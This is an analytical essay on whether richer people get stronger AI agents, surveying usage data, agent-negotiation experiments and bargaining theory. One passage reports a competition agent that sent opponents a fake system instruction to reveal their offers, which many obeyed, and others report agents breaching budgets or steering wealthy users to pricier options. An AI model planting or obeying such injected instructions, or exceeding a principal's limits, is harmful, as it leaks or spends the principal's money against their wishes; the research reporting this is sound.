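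Public tests may understate how far open models lag, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The longer lag is probably the better estimate for unfamiliar jobs, such as a dispute over an unusual contract.

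Open models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on Artificial Analysis's index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points. A person using GLM-5.2 in June had an agent that would have been near the top in early spring but was nine points behind that of a richer opponent using Claude Fable 5.

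For many jobs the difference may not matter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success.

Open models don't remove the cost of computing power either. The largest ones are too big for a home computer, so most people would have to rent a machine or pay a company to run them. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, and each attack cost about $1,000. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a good home graphics card take up to a year to match the best closed models. Sharp and colleagues add that once anyone can download a model, the limits become computing power, engineering and expertise, and the rich have more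 of all three. Open models do provide a minimum level of capability that rises every few months and that no seller can take away.

### Cheap agents and agents from employers

Free and cheap agents such as Muse and Dots also raise the minimum capability, but only for people who use them. Chatbots have been free for years, yet *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that about half of American adults still don't use them (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Six in ten non-users said lack of interest was a major reason, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

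Many more people use chatbots than delegate real work to AI. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, analysed a 2025 US Census Bureau survey that asked what households had used AI for in the previous two months. About 57% had used it for something, most often to look up facts. Only 4.6% had used it for a task they would otherwise have hired someone to do, which is the survey answer closest to what a personal agent does. The survey came before Muse and Dots, so that share has probably risen.

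People at every income level refuse to use AI, which weakens the link between wealth and agent capability. A millionaire who refuses has less agent capability than a student with a free account. About a third of the non-users in the census survey had actively opted out, and Ford and Ford found that income was a weak predictor of which non-users had done so.

Employers could further weaken the link between wealth and agent capability by giving people better agents than they could afford. In the Pew survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, though some of them may have used their own accounts. A junior programmer might spend all day running agents that cost more than her rent. But those agents act for the company, which probably won't let her use them in a dispute with her landlord. If she asks for a raise, the company may even use them to negotiate against her. She can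 still apply her skill at directing agents to get more out of a cheap one of her own.

Employers also provide AI unevenly. Ford and Ford cite a study of 850,000 American firms, with data from 2018, in which the firms that adopted AI tended to be larger and have more educated people. They also cite a survey of 100,000 Danish workers in which those who didn't use ChatGPT were held back mainly by their employers' restrictions and the need for training. Agents from employers may therefore go mostly to people with good office jobs, who are already better off than average. That would help people in the middle of the wealth ranking catch up with those at the top, but it wouldn't help those at the bottom.

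### Access by vetting and early access

Money alone cannot buy access to some models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for cybersecurity and biology research that the company offers only to organisations it has vetted. Security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes. Mythos has the same underlying model and price per token as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in dangerous areas.

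This gives vetted organisations a large advantage in a narrow field. Mythos 5.2 can find and test software flaws in cases where Fable would refuse. On a test of scientific research, where Fable's safeguards rarely intervene, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. For negotiating a lease or organising a petition, a vetted laboratory has no better model than a Fable subscriber does.

Early access to a whole new model is a broader advantage, but it has been short. Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to selected partners, including Apple and Nvidia, in early April 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. The company at first thought the model too disruptive for general release, but it launched a public version with safeguards about two months later, on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for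 general use* (2026).

In October, Google likewise released Gemini 4 Carbon first to selected cybersecurity defenders. Franzen reports that it was still in limited release on November 9 and that it beat Fable 5.2 on a test of business automation, 53.9% to 51.4%. So for at least twelve days, a small group chosen for its security work also had a slightly better model for some ordinary office tasks.

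Insiders can get early access to new models without any vetting for safety. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, it published praise from engineers at the software companies Vercel and Datadog, who must already have been using it. The Vercel engineer described finishing in a few days projects that had taken weeks with other models. Staff at AI companies presumably get new models even earlier.

This kind of access follows institutional position more closely than personal wealth. A hospital's security team may qualify for Mythos 5.2, while a billionaire who wants help with a personal purchase does not. Nationality can matter as well. US export controls halted access to an earlier version, Mythos 5, for a time. After the government approved, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations, and foreign buyers could not have obtained it by offering more money.

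But institutional position and wealth often go together. Apple and Nvidia are among the most valuable companies in the world, and a firm needs money and connections to become an AI company's launch partner. Anthropic later extended the partner programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, but not to individuals. A rich person who owns a company with access can benefit from it in a way that an employee can't, because the owner gets the profits.

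### Who uses AI now

Surveys show that AI use rises with income, but the connection is loose. In the Pew survey, 41% of lower-income adults, 49% of middle-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots. The census data that Ford and Ford analysed show a steeper rise, from 39% of households with incomes under $25,000 to 76% of those with $150,000 or more.

Education seems to matter at least as much. AI use rose from 42% among people who had never been to college to 80% among those with a graduate degree. When Ford and Ford took income, age and other factors into account, a bachelor's degree still raised the chance of using AI by about 15 percentage points. Among people who used AI, income was only weakly related to how many different things they used it for, but those with bachelor's degrees reported about 19% more kinds of use than those who hadn't been to college.

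*Socioeconomic Disparities in AI Awareness* (Wang, Zhou and Liu, 2026), a study of 10,087 American adults, also tied AI use more closely to education than to income, according to the publisher's announcement (Taylor & Francis, *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*). The study deserves less weight than its date suggests because its data are from 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot. Ford and Ford also point out that its measure of use had no option for people who didn't use AI. The newer census data are stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

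Age weakens the connection with wealth in particular. Pew found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, a wider gap than the one between income groups. Older people tend to have lower incomes than people in mid-career but more wealth, so many of the wealthiest households are among the least likely to use AI. This may change, since people now in their forties will presumably keep their habits of using AI when they retire. A wealthy retiree can also pay someone else to run the agents.

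We can learn little about the very rich from these surveys. They measure income instead of wealth, and the top bracket in the census data includes both a pair of schoolteachers and a billionaire. They also count someone with a free account the same as someone who pays $500 a month. If the rich pull ahead mostly by spending more after they start, the percentages won't show it.

In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the journalist James O'Malley (2026) writes that his $20 ChatGPT plan sometimes cut him off for hours or days, but he decided he couldn't really afford the $100 plan alongside his mortgage and other subscriptions. On the invented scale, he gave up 3.5 points that a richer person would have bought without thinking. O'Malley expects that the amount of intelligence people can apply to a problem will come to rise smoothly with what they can pay. That is plausible for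 heavy users like him, but most people who look up a few facts a week would never reach the usage limit.

### Who gains most from the same tool

Even if everyone had the same agent, some people would get more out of it than others. The best-known evidence that AI can narrow gaps between workers comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. According to Ford and Ford, productivity rose by 15% on average, and most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled workers. Novices can learn more from suggested answers than veterans who already know them.

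Otis and colleagues found that AI had uneven effects on entrepreneurs in Kenya. Sharp and colleagues cite this study to support their point that equal access can still bring unequal benefits.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. Support workers deal with similar problems all day, and their employer has already decided what a good answer looks like. An entrepreneur has to choose which problem to work on and which suggestions to ignore, and bad advice that sounds sensible can cost money. Personal agents will do both kinds of work, from disputing a phone bill, which is more like customer support, to deciding whether to sell a house, which is more like running a business.

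People also seem to ask chatbots for different things depending on their social and economic status. Ford and Ford describe a study by Bassignana and colleagues (2025) that surveyed 1,000 adults in the United States and Britain and collected 6,482 of their real prompts. Higher-status people used chatbots more often for writing, coding and data analysis, while lower-status people asked more about entertainment and general knowledge. The difference could reflect their jobs as much as their skill, since someone who never handles data at work has little reason to ask for help with it.

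Sharp and colleagues doubt that the levelling effect will carry over from assistants to agents. The call-centre assistant helped a person do a job, whereas an agent may do the whole job with little human help. That could help or hurt novices. If the agent does everything, a novice's lack of skill no longer limits the work, so a novice and an expert who give the same instruction should get the same result. But novices gained in the call centre because they did the work, and an employer with capable agents may no longer need them.

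When people use agents for their own affairs, how much they gain also depends on how much they own. Suppose the same free agent finds everyone a savings account or investment that pays one percentage point more a year, at no extra risk. Someone with $1,000 in savings gains $10 a year, and someone with $1 million gains $10,000.

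## Experiments in which unequal agents negotiate

Researchers have tested whether stronger AI agents get better terms by having agents of different quality bargain with one another. The stronger agent usually gains something, from 1 or 2% of the price to more than 10%. But an agent's instructions and which company made its model can matter as much as the model's general capability.

### A market for second-hand goods

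The experiment closest to real trade is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agents and gave each participant $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals without consulting anyone. The goods included a snowboard, a broken folding bike and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

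Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged the goods from only one market, an all-Opus one, and didn't learn which it was until they had answered a survey. That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

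In the mixed markets, the same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average participant took part in only 5.4 deals in the real market. Anthropic also compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. It estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold the broken bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

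The two price effects nearly cancel when both sides use the same model, so upgrading everyone's agent would change prices much less than upgrading only one side's. On Anthropic's estimates, two Opus agents would agree on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would. But a Haiku buyer facing an Opus seller pays $5.13 more than an Opus buyer facing a Haiku seller, a difference of about a quarter of the mean price.

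An item listed by an Opus agent was about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Anthropic also warns that the completed sales weren't a random sample. If Opus agents were better at spotting good opportunities, the price comparison may overstate what they gained by haggling, although the people they represented would benefit either way.

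The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with their colleagues. One of them asked for an agent that wouldn't haggle much, because they wanted to seem nice to coworkers. Anthropic didn't try to make the market competitive, and the sums were small. A car dealer's agent would probably press harder, and a customer spending $20,000 might also watch the agent more closely.

### Whether the losers noticed

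After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that neither side had an unfair advantage. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were more satisfied with their Opus deals by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily explain a difference that small.

Anthropic also asked people to rank the four markets by what they had bought and sold in each. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If the model made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

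These people were unusually well placed to notice a difference, since they saw the results of all four markets. Someone who uses an agent in ordinary life sees only the deal it made and can't tell what a better agent would have got, so a buyer unsure what a used lamp is worth won't notice paying $2.45 more for it.

They may also have noticed and not much cared. The rankings covered the goods as well as the prices, so a Haiku agent that found the right book could rank above an Opus agent that got a bargain on the wrong one. One Opus agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The survey can't distinguish people who missed a loss from people who found it unimportant.

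The distinction matters more for a lease or a salary. A tenant who thinks their agent did well has no reason to complain or to pay for a better one next time. Some proposals would therefore require agents to disclose their quality.

### Cars, electronics and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested larger purchases, though only in simulation. Nine models negotiated, as both buyers and sellers, over 50 real products, including vehicles, electronics and houses. The researchers gave both agents the retail price, but gave only the seller's agent the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer's agent had to get the lowest price it could within a budget that ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

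Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of having a weaker agent, treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. In 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal, they compared the prices with those that two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed on. Buyers with weak agents paid 1.1 to 2.1% more, and sellers with weak agents received 6.9 to 14.1% less.

Zhu and colleagues describe these sellers as earning 7 to 14% less, but the figures measure the fall in the sale price. Profit falls by a larger percentage because the seller's costs stay the same. A dealer who buys a car for $16,000 and sells it for $20,000 makes $4,000. If a weak agent sells the car for 7% less, the dealer loses $1,400, or 35% of the profit.

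The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in the full set of matchups. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points against a GPT-3.5 buyer. If this holds generally, a household with a weaker agent would lose only a little when it shops, but more when it sells its car or house, or when one of its members applies for a job, since applicants are sellers too.

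Project Deal gives little support for such a difference, since its estimates for buyers and sellers were almost equal. The results may differ because Zhu's agents all began with a published retail price. A capable seller could hold to that price, and even a capable buyer could only lower it a little. In Project Deal, people chose their own asking prices for things like a hand-painted jack-o'-lantern, which has no retail price.

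Weaker agents also broke their instructions more often. The smaller Qwen model accepted prices above its principal's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so only the principals with the least to spend were at risk.

These models are all old. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-3.5 is older, and a free agent in late 2026 is much better than either, so blunders such as overspending have probably become rarer. But Zhu and colleagues found that bargaining results improved steadily across six sizes of Qwen model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the pattern doesn't depend on one bad model. The smallest of those models struggle with simple instructions, though, and the improvement may not continue among models that can all follow instructions and do the arithmetic.

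### How large the gain is and who gets it

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used newer models and measured the size of the surplus and how it was divided, neither of which can be determined from the price alone. In each of their 9,840 negotiations, a manufacturer that could make a product for $30 a unit dealt with a shop that could sell it for $60. The two had to agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds. Only the shop's agent knew whether demand would be high or low. Ordering too little would lose sales and ordering too much would leave unsold stock, so either mistake reduced the surplus available to the two sides.

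The experiment tested a strong, a middling and a weak model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the strong ones achieved 98.9% of the largest possible surplus and the weak ones 91.0%. In 19.2% of the negotiations between weak models, one side accepted a contract on which it could expect to lose money. The rate was 0.6% for middling models and zero for strong ones. Nearly all of these contracts came from two models that don't reason before they answer.

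Better agents can leave both parties better off, and they can also change how the gains are divided. Liang and Xu had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargain with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for each combination.

| | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Seller uses GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

The stronger model did better in both roles. Buyers who upgraded gained 10.4 percentage points against a weak seller but only 2.7 against a strong one. Sellers who upgraded gained 6.7 points against a weak buyer and 14.4 against a strong one. The seller's model therefore mattered somewhat more than the buyer's. Zhu and colleagues also found this, but their difference was much larger. When the two models faced each other, GPT-5.2 held out longer as a seller than GPT-5-mini did, and earned $931 on average compared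 with $680.

Capability rank predicted results less well when the models came from different companies. In negotiations between copies of the same model, buyers got about 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the three companies' strongest models negotiated with one another, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, and GPT-5.2 took 55% and 43%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, even though it had been about as good as GPT-5.2 at achieving the full surplus against its own copy. Gemini tended to open by claiming 82 to 92% of the surplus for itself, while Qwen as a seller mostly proposed a price equal to its costs plus a margin.

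Liang and Xu conclude that the advantage of a more capable model doesn't hold between models from different companies. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because they matched only the strongest models across companies. If they had matched one company's best model against another's weakest, the gap in capability might well have decided the result. They did show that a strong general model can be a soft bargainer. A buyer who chooses the most expensive model may therefore choose badly, while a careful person with less money could look up which affordable model bargains well.

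The patience written into the agents' instructions affected the outcome more than the model's rank or maker did. Each agent's instructions stated how quickly the deal lost value for each side. A side with a patience of 0.9 lost 10% of the deal's value with each extra round, and a side with 0.4 lost 60%. In negotiations between OpenAI's two models, buyers got about 67% of the surplus when they had 0.9 and the seller had 0.4, and about 26% when the figures were reversed. The agents only loosely followed the formula that bargaining theory gives for this effect. Across all nine models, buyers got 40% when the formula predicted 13%, and 71% when it predicted 91%.

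In Liang and Xu's analysis, four factors (patience, the model's rank, the level of demand and who made the first offer) together explained only about 15% of the variation in shares between negotiations. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. The analysis didn't include the model's maker as a factor.

A principal can overstate their patience in an agent's instructions for free, which might help people who are in a hurry because they are short of money. When a principal's true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers with instructions that exaggerated it to 0.9, but only three did better as buyers. However, the opposing agent received the exaggerated figure as a fact. A rich tenant who can afford a month in a hotel doesn't need to exaggerate, and a poorer tenant who does might not be believed if the landlord's agent can see when their current lease ends.

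GPT-5.2 reached agreement sooner when Liang and Xu raised its reasoning effort, but buyers' shares stayed about the same. They seem to have given both sides the same reasoning effort, so we can't tell whether one side would gain by paying for more reasoning than the other.

### Strategic games without haggling

Two further experiments used simple games instead of negotiations. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026), ten open-weight models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters played five one-round games against one another. The correlation between a model's size and its payoff was 0.37, so size accounted for only about 14% of the variation in payoffs.

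The results depended heavily on the game. A 3-billion-parameter model, tied for the smallest, did best in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The right strategy is to bid what the item is worth, and the small model always did. In a game where two firms decide how much to produce, the largest model scored 49 out of 100 and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 8. This is fairly weak evidence about personal agents, which will talk, make counteroffers and run on much stronger models. But it suggests that the benefit of a bigger model varies a lot between kinds of deals.

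Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, found a larger gap in a game about sharing a restaurant bill. Five agents each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the total equally. Everyone is better off if all five order cheaply, but each one gains by ordering the expensive meal because the others pay most of the extra cost. In each of ten rounds, the agents announced their orders publicly and then made their actual choices in private.

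A single agent running on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did badly among agents from other companies. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged 0.82 points a round while they averaged 2.37. With four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it averaged 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. The Llama agent behaved as if announcements were promises. When the others announced cheap meals, it ordered one too, but they ordered expensive ones. Letting it announce last made its results worse.

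Yet Llama wasn't bad at the game in general. Five Llama agents together averaged 2.99 points, because nearly all of them ordered cheaply, while five GPT-5.2 agents averaged only 2.00. An agent can therefore do well among others like itself and still lose heavily to agents that treat promises differently. Claude and GPT agents at the same table did equally well, and the gaps were much smaller in the other five games, where the other agents gained less from one agent's trust. Even so, people might choose Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, because it is cheap.

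### The principal's own skill

Two people with the same model may still get different results because one writes better instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write instructions for both a buying agent and a selling agent, which would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could otherwise get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the surplus was $4,000. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and they earned larger bonuses if their agents won more of the surplus.

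Everyone therefore had the same goal and the same information about the car, but results varied at least as much as when people haggled directly. Personal characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about their principals. A numerical representation of text explained about 63%, presumably because it captured differences in the instructions. Using better models made little difference.

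Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goals effectively. They warn that this skill could become a new source of inequality. It might also weaken the connection between wealth and agent capability, unless the rich hire fluent people.

In Project Deal, by contrast, the model mattered, but instructions to bargain aggressively didn't. People who gave them were no more likely to sell their goods and didn't pay less for what they bought. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set asking prices that were $26 higher on average.

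The two experiments may conflict less than they seem. Anthropic tested only whether people asked for aggression, while Imas and colleagues let participants write a complete strategy. Anthropic also prepared everyone's instructions through an interview, so poor writers got as much help as good ones. If the interview explains the difference in results, an agent that asks sensible questions of the person it represents could remove much of the advantage fluent writers have.

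Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested written instructions on a much larger scale by holding a competition in which people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The paper's first version covered about 120,000 negotiations, and Liang and Xu give the total for the later version as 182,812, with agents written by 286 people. In the first version, all the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in model quality can't explain who won.

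Warm agents, whose instructions emphasised friendliness and empathy, reached agreement more often. They also earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, where agents could trade concessions on several issues. In negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more. More frequent deals can make up for smaller gains from each one. For example, an agent that wins $40 in 90% of its negotiations averages $36, while one that wins $50 in 60% of them averages $30.

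MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent instructed to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents kept walking away from it. An agent called Therapist 2.0 was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible, and it did well both at reaching deals and at profiting from them. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for every negotiation by working out which issues mattered most and when to walk away.

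One successful agent cheated by sending its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, with an assurance that the answers would stay hidden. Many gave away their private information. An agent running on a stronger model might recognize this trick and protect its principal from a loss that has little to do with haggling. The competition didn't test this, because all the agents ran on the same model.

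Good instructions are also easy to copy. Once somebody publishes the text behind an agent like NegoMate, anyone with a free account can paste it in. The rich could pay specialists to keep writing better instructions and not publish them, but neither the competition nor the car experiment tested how long that advantage would last.

### Agents that cost rich people money

A larger budget can lead to a worse deal. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents with large budgets bargained less hard and tended to accept any price within the budget, despite instructions to get the lowest one possible. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the least favourable budget level than at the most favourable one. Some agents with large budgets even paid more than the retail price, often after answering the seller's question about how much they could spend.

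Part of the difference may come from the experiment's design. However badly it bargains, an agent with a budget 10% below the retail price gets a discount of at least 10% on any deal it closes, unless it breaks the limit. A rich person can also avoid the problem by giving the agent a smaller budget. Overpaying was also a fault of the weaker models, since DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's three newest ones in the test never overpaid.

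Newer agents have a related fault. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the emails and personal profiles of invented users, and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. The options and the wording of the requests didn't depend on the user's wealth, but eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month (about $3,400 a year) for insurance.

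That extra money often bought wealthier users more direct flights and more comprehensive insurance, which many rich people would prefer. The models were clearly at fault only when the user had asked for the cheapest option. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Stating a maximum price in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models. Hiding the user's financial information largely removed it, but hiding other details, such as the user's job, sometimes widened it. The agents could also infer from a couple of emails about investments that a user was rich.

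The effect is real, but it does little to offset the advantages of wealth. A price limit is free to set, and a rich person's assistant can set one. Rich people who don't set one lose some money on flights and insurance, which they can easily spare, but they keep all their bargaining power over their tenants and employees.

### The size of the advantage

Some of these experiments measured prices and others measured shares of the surplus, but both can be roughly converted to dollars using the used Camry. If two equally good agents split the $4,000 surplus evenly, the price is $20,000. A buyer whose weak agent pays 1.1 to 2.1% more, as in Zhu's simulation, would lose $220 to $420. In Liang and Xu's experiment, upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained a buyer 2.7 to 10.4 percentage points of the surplus, which would be $108 to $416 on this car. The two estimates are surprisingly close, given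 that one comes from consumer goods and the other from factory contracts.

The estimates are further apart for sellers. A price 7% lower would cost the seller of the Camry $1,400, whereas the upgrade to GPT-5.2 was worth only $268 to $576. A 14% cut, the top of Zhu's range, would put the price below the $18,000 the seller could get from a trade-in, so a sensible agent would refuse it. Results from the newer models suggest that sellers do lose money, but less than Zhu's percentages imply.

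The price differences in Project Deal were proportionally larger than those for Zhu's buyers, at 12 to 13% of the mean price on either side. Second-hand odds and ends have no standard price, so a skilled agent has more room to negotiate. Rents and salaries probably leave less room than these items but more than used cars. A job applicant who settles for 2% less on a $50,000 salary loses $1,000 a year, and later rises may build on the lower figure.

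All of these estimates compare one agent with another. No experiment gave one side hundreds of agents to search for alternatives while the other had only one, even though running many agents is one of the main things extra money can buy. The closest evidence is the two additional deals Opus users made in Project Deal, where the agents had to find trading partners as part of their work. The models tested also predate the strongest ones of late 2026, so the gap between a free agent and the best available one could now be wider or narrower than the gaps researchers tested.

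None of these experiments assigned agents according to people's actual wealth. Random assignment is the right way to measure the effect of a better model, but rich people would also have larger budgets, better outside options and more time to wait. Some of those differences might make a strong agent more valuable, and others might make it less valuable, as when an agent with a large budget settles too early. Priyanshu and colleagues did vary wealth, but they used invented people, and their agents only recommended products.

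None of these experiments followed the same people through a series of deals with serious money at stake. A landlord and a tenant may negotiate every year, and each side's agent could learn how the other bargains. With experience, the tenant's agent might catch up, or the landlord's might learn exactly how much the tenant will concede. The restaurant game comes closest to testing this, although its agents played for points. Its lone Llama agent was still losing in the tenth round.

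## How far bargaining theory lets a stronger agent gain

A rich person can bring both a better agent and a better bargaining position to a negotiation. A better position means having savings that let them wait, other offers to fall back on, and enough money that losing the deal wouldn't hurt much. They would keep this advantage even if everyone had the same agent. Economists understand position much better than skill because John Nash, whose papers of the early 1950s founded modern bargaining theory, assumed that both parties were highly rational and "equal in bargaining skill".

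According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists before Nash mostly thought that the result of haggling depended on "bargaining ability", a vague notion that nobody could model. Nash instead predicted the result from what each party wanted, how each felt about risk and what each would get without a deal.

### Nash's solution and bargaining power

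Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. Suppose a seller values an item at $20 and a buyer values it at $30, so the surplus is $10. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 20 and the buyer gains 30 − *p*. The product is largest at $25, which splits the surplus evenly.

To allow for unequal bargainers, economists use an asymmetric version that maximises

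(*p* − 20)ᵅ × (30 − *p*)¹⁻ᵅ,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the seller's bargaining power. The solution is *p* = 20 + 10α, so α is simply the seller's share of the surplus. Raising it from one half to three quarters lifts the price from $25 to $27.50. Even a seller with all the bargaining power could charge only $30, which is $5 more than the even split, unless the buyer's agent blundered into paying more than the item was worth.

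The formula doesn't explain where α comes from, so we can't simply read α as agent capability. If a seller's agent wins 60% of the surplus and we then say that it had a bargaining power of 0.6, we have only described the result. The economist Thomas Schelling had already criticized this kind of reasoning in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he granted that bargaining skill is an advantage if the term means only that "negotiations are won by those who win".

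### Patience and the fear of losing the deal

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) attributes bargaining power to patience. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, and each round of delay reduces its value to them. Their patience, δ, is measured as in Liang and Xu's experiment.

The first party has to offer the second at least as much as the second could get by refusing and making its own proposal a round later. The same holds when the second party proposes. If *x* is the share the first party keeps when it proposes, and *y* is the share the second keeps when it proposes, then

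1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*.

Solving these gives the first proposer a share of

*x* = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both parties have a patience of 0.95, the proposer gets 51%. If the other party's patience is only 0.90, the proposer gets 69%. The more patient party would still get 66% if the less patient one went first.

AI agents can exchange offers very quickly, so a deal may lose almost no value in a single round. As the time between offers shrinks towards zero, the advantage of going first disappears, but the more patient party still gets a larger share. In this example, that share approaches about 67% whoever starts, because the split depends on how fast the deal loses value for one party relative to the other.

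Fear of losing the deal has a similar effect. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that a risk of breakdown can lead parties towards Nash's solution, just as impatience can. Suppose the seller of the $20 item is poor and badly needs the sale, so that a gain of $4 feels only twice as good as a gain of $1. If the seller's satisfaction is the square root of the gain and the buyer's is the gain itself, the price under Nash's solution is $23.33 instead of $25, and the seller gets a third of the surplus even though the two parties are equally skilled.

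Giving everyone the same agent would leave these differences in place. A better agent can't pay a tenant's hotel bill while the tenant holds out for a lower rent. But it can hide how urgently the tenant needs a home, or find another flat, and much of the benefit of a more capable agent probably comes from these two abilities.

Rubinstein also studied a case in which each round costs a party a fixed amount of money instead of a percentage of the deal. If the party with the lower cost proposes first, it gets the entire surplus, however small the difference in cost. Agents' token fees are such a cost. Taken literally, the model implies that an agent that costs two cents a round and proposes first would take everything from one that costs fifty cents. Real negotiations are unlikely to work this way, but a principal who pays a lot per round has a reason to settle early.

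Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out another problem. If the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and each round of delay reduces its value by less than 1%, the theory allows any division. They thought this case unusual, but agents that make an offer every second would often be in it, and skill, stubbornness or habit could then settle the price.

People don't follow Rubinstein's formula exactly either. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal patience and found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the outcome. Its best-fitting model included a bias towards refusing unequal offers. An impatient person may therefore do better than the formula predicts, but an agent without that bias might accept the unequal offer.

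### Another offer as a cap

If another seller offers $26, the buyer who faces a price of $27.50 can gain $4 instead of $2.50 by switching, so the first seller can't charge more than $26, however capable its agent is. The offer saves the buyer $1.50 of the $2.50 lost to the first seller's greater bargaining power.

An outside offer at $28 wouldn't help the buyer, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay $27.50. Economists had often assumed that any outside option improves a party's terms, even one it wouldn't use. On that view, the $28 offer guarantees the buyer a gain of $2, and the parties bargain over the remaining $8. A seller who took three quarters of that would charge $26. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two views and found more support for the view that an option matters only if the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it.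 A weak agent that finds ten mediocre offers may therefore gain nothing for its principal.

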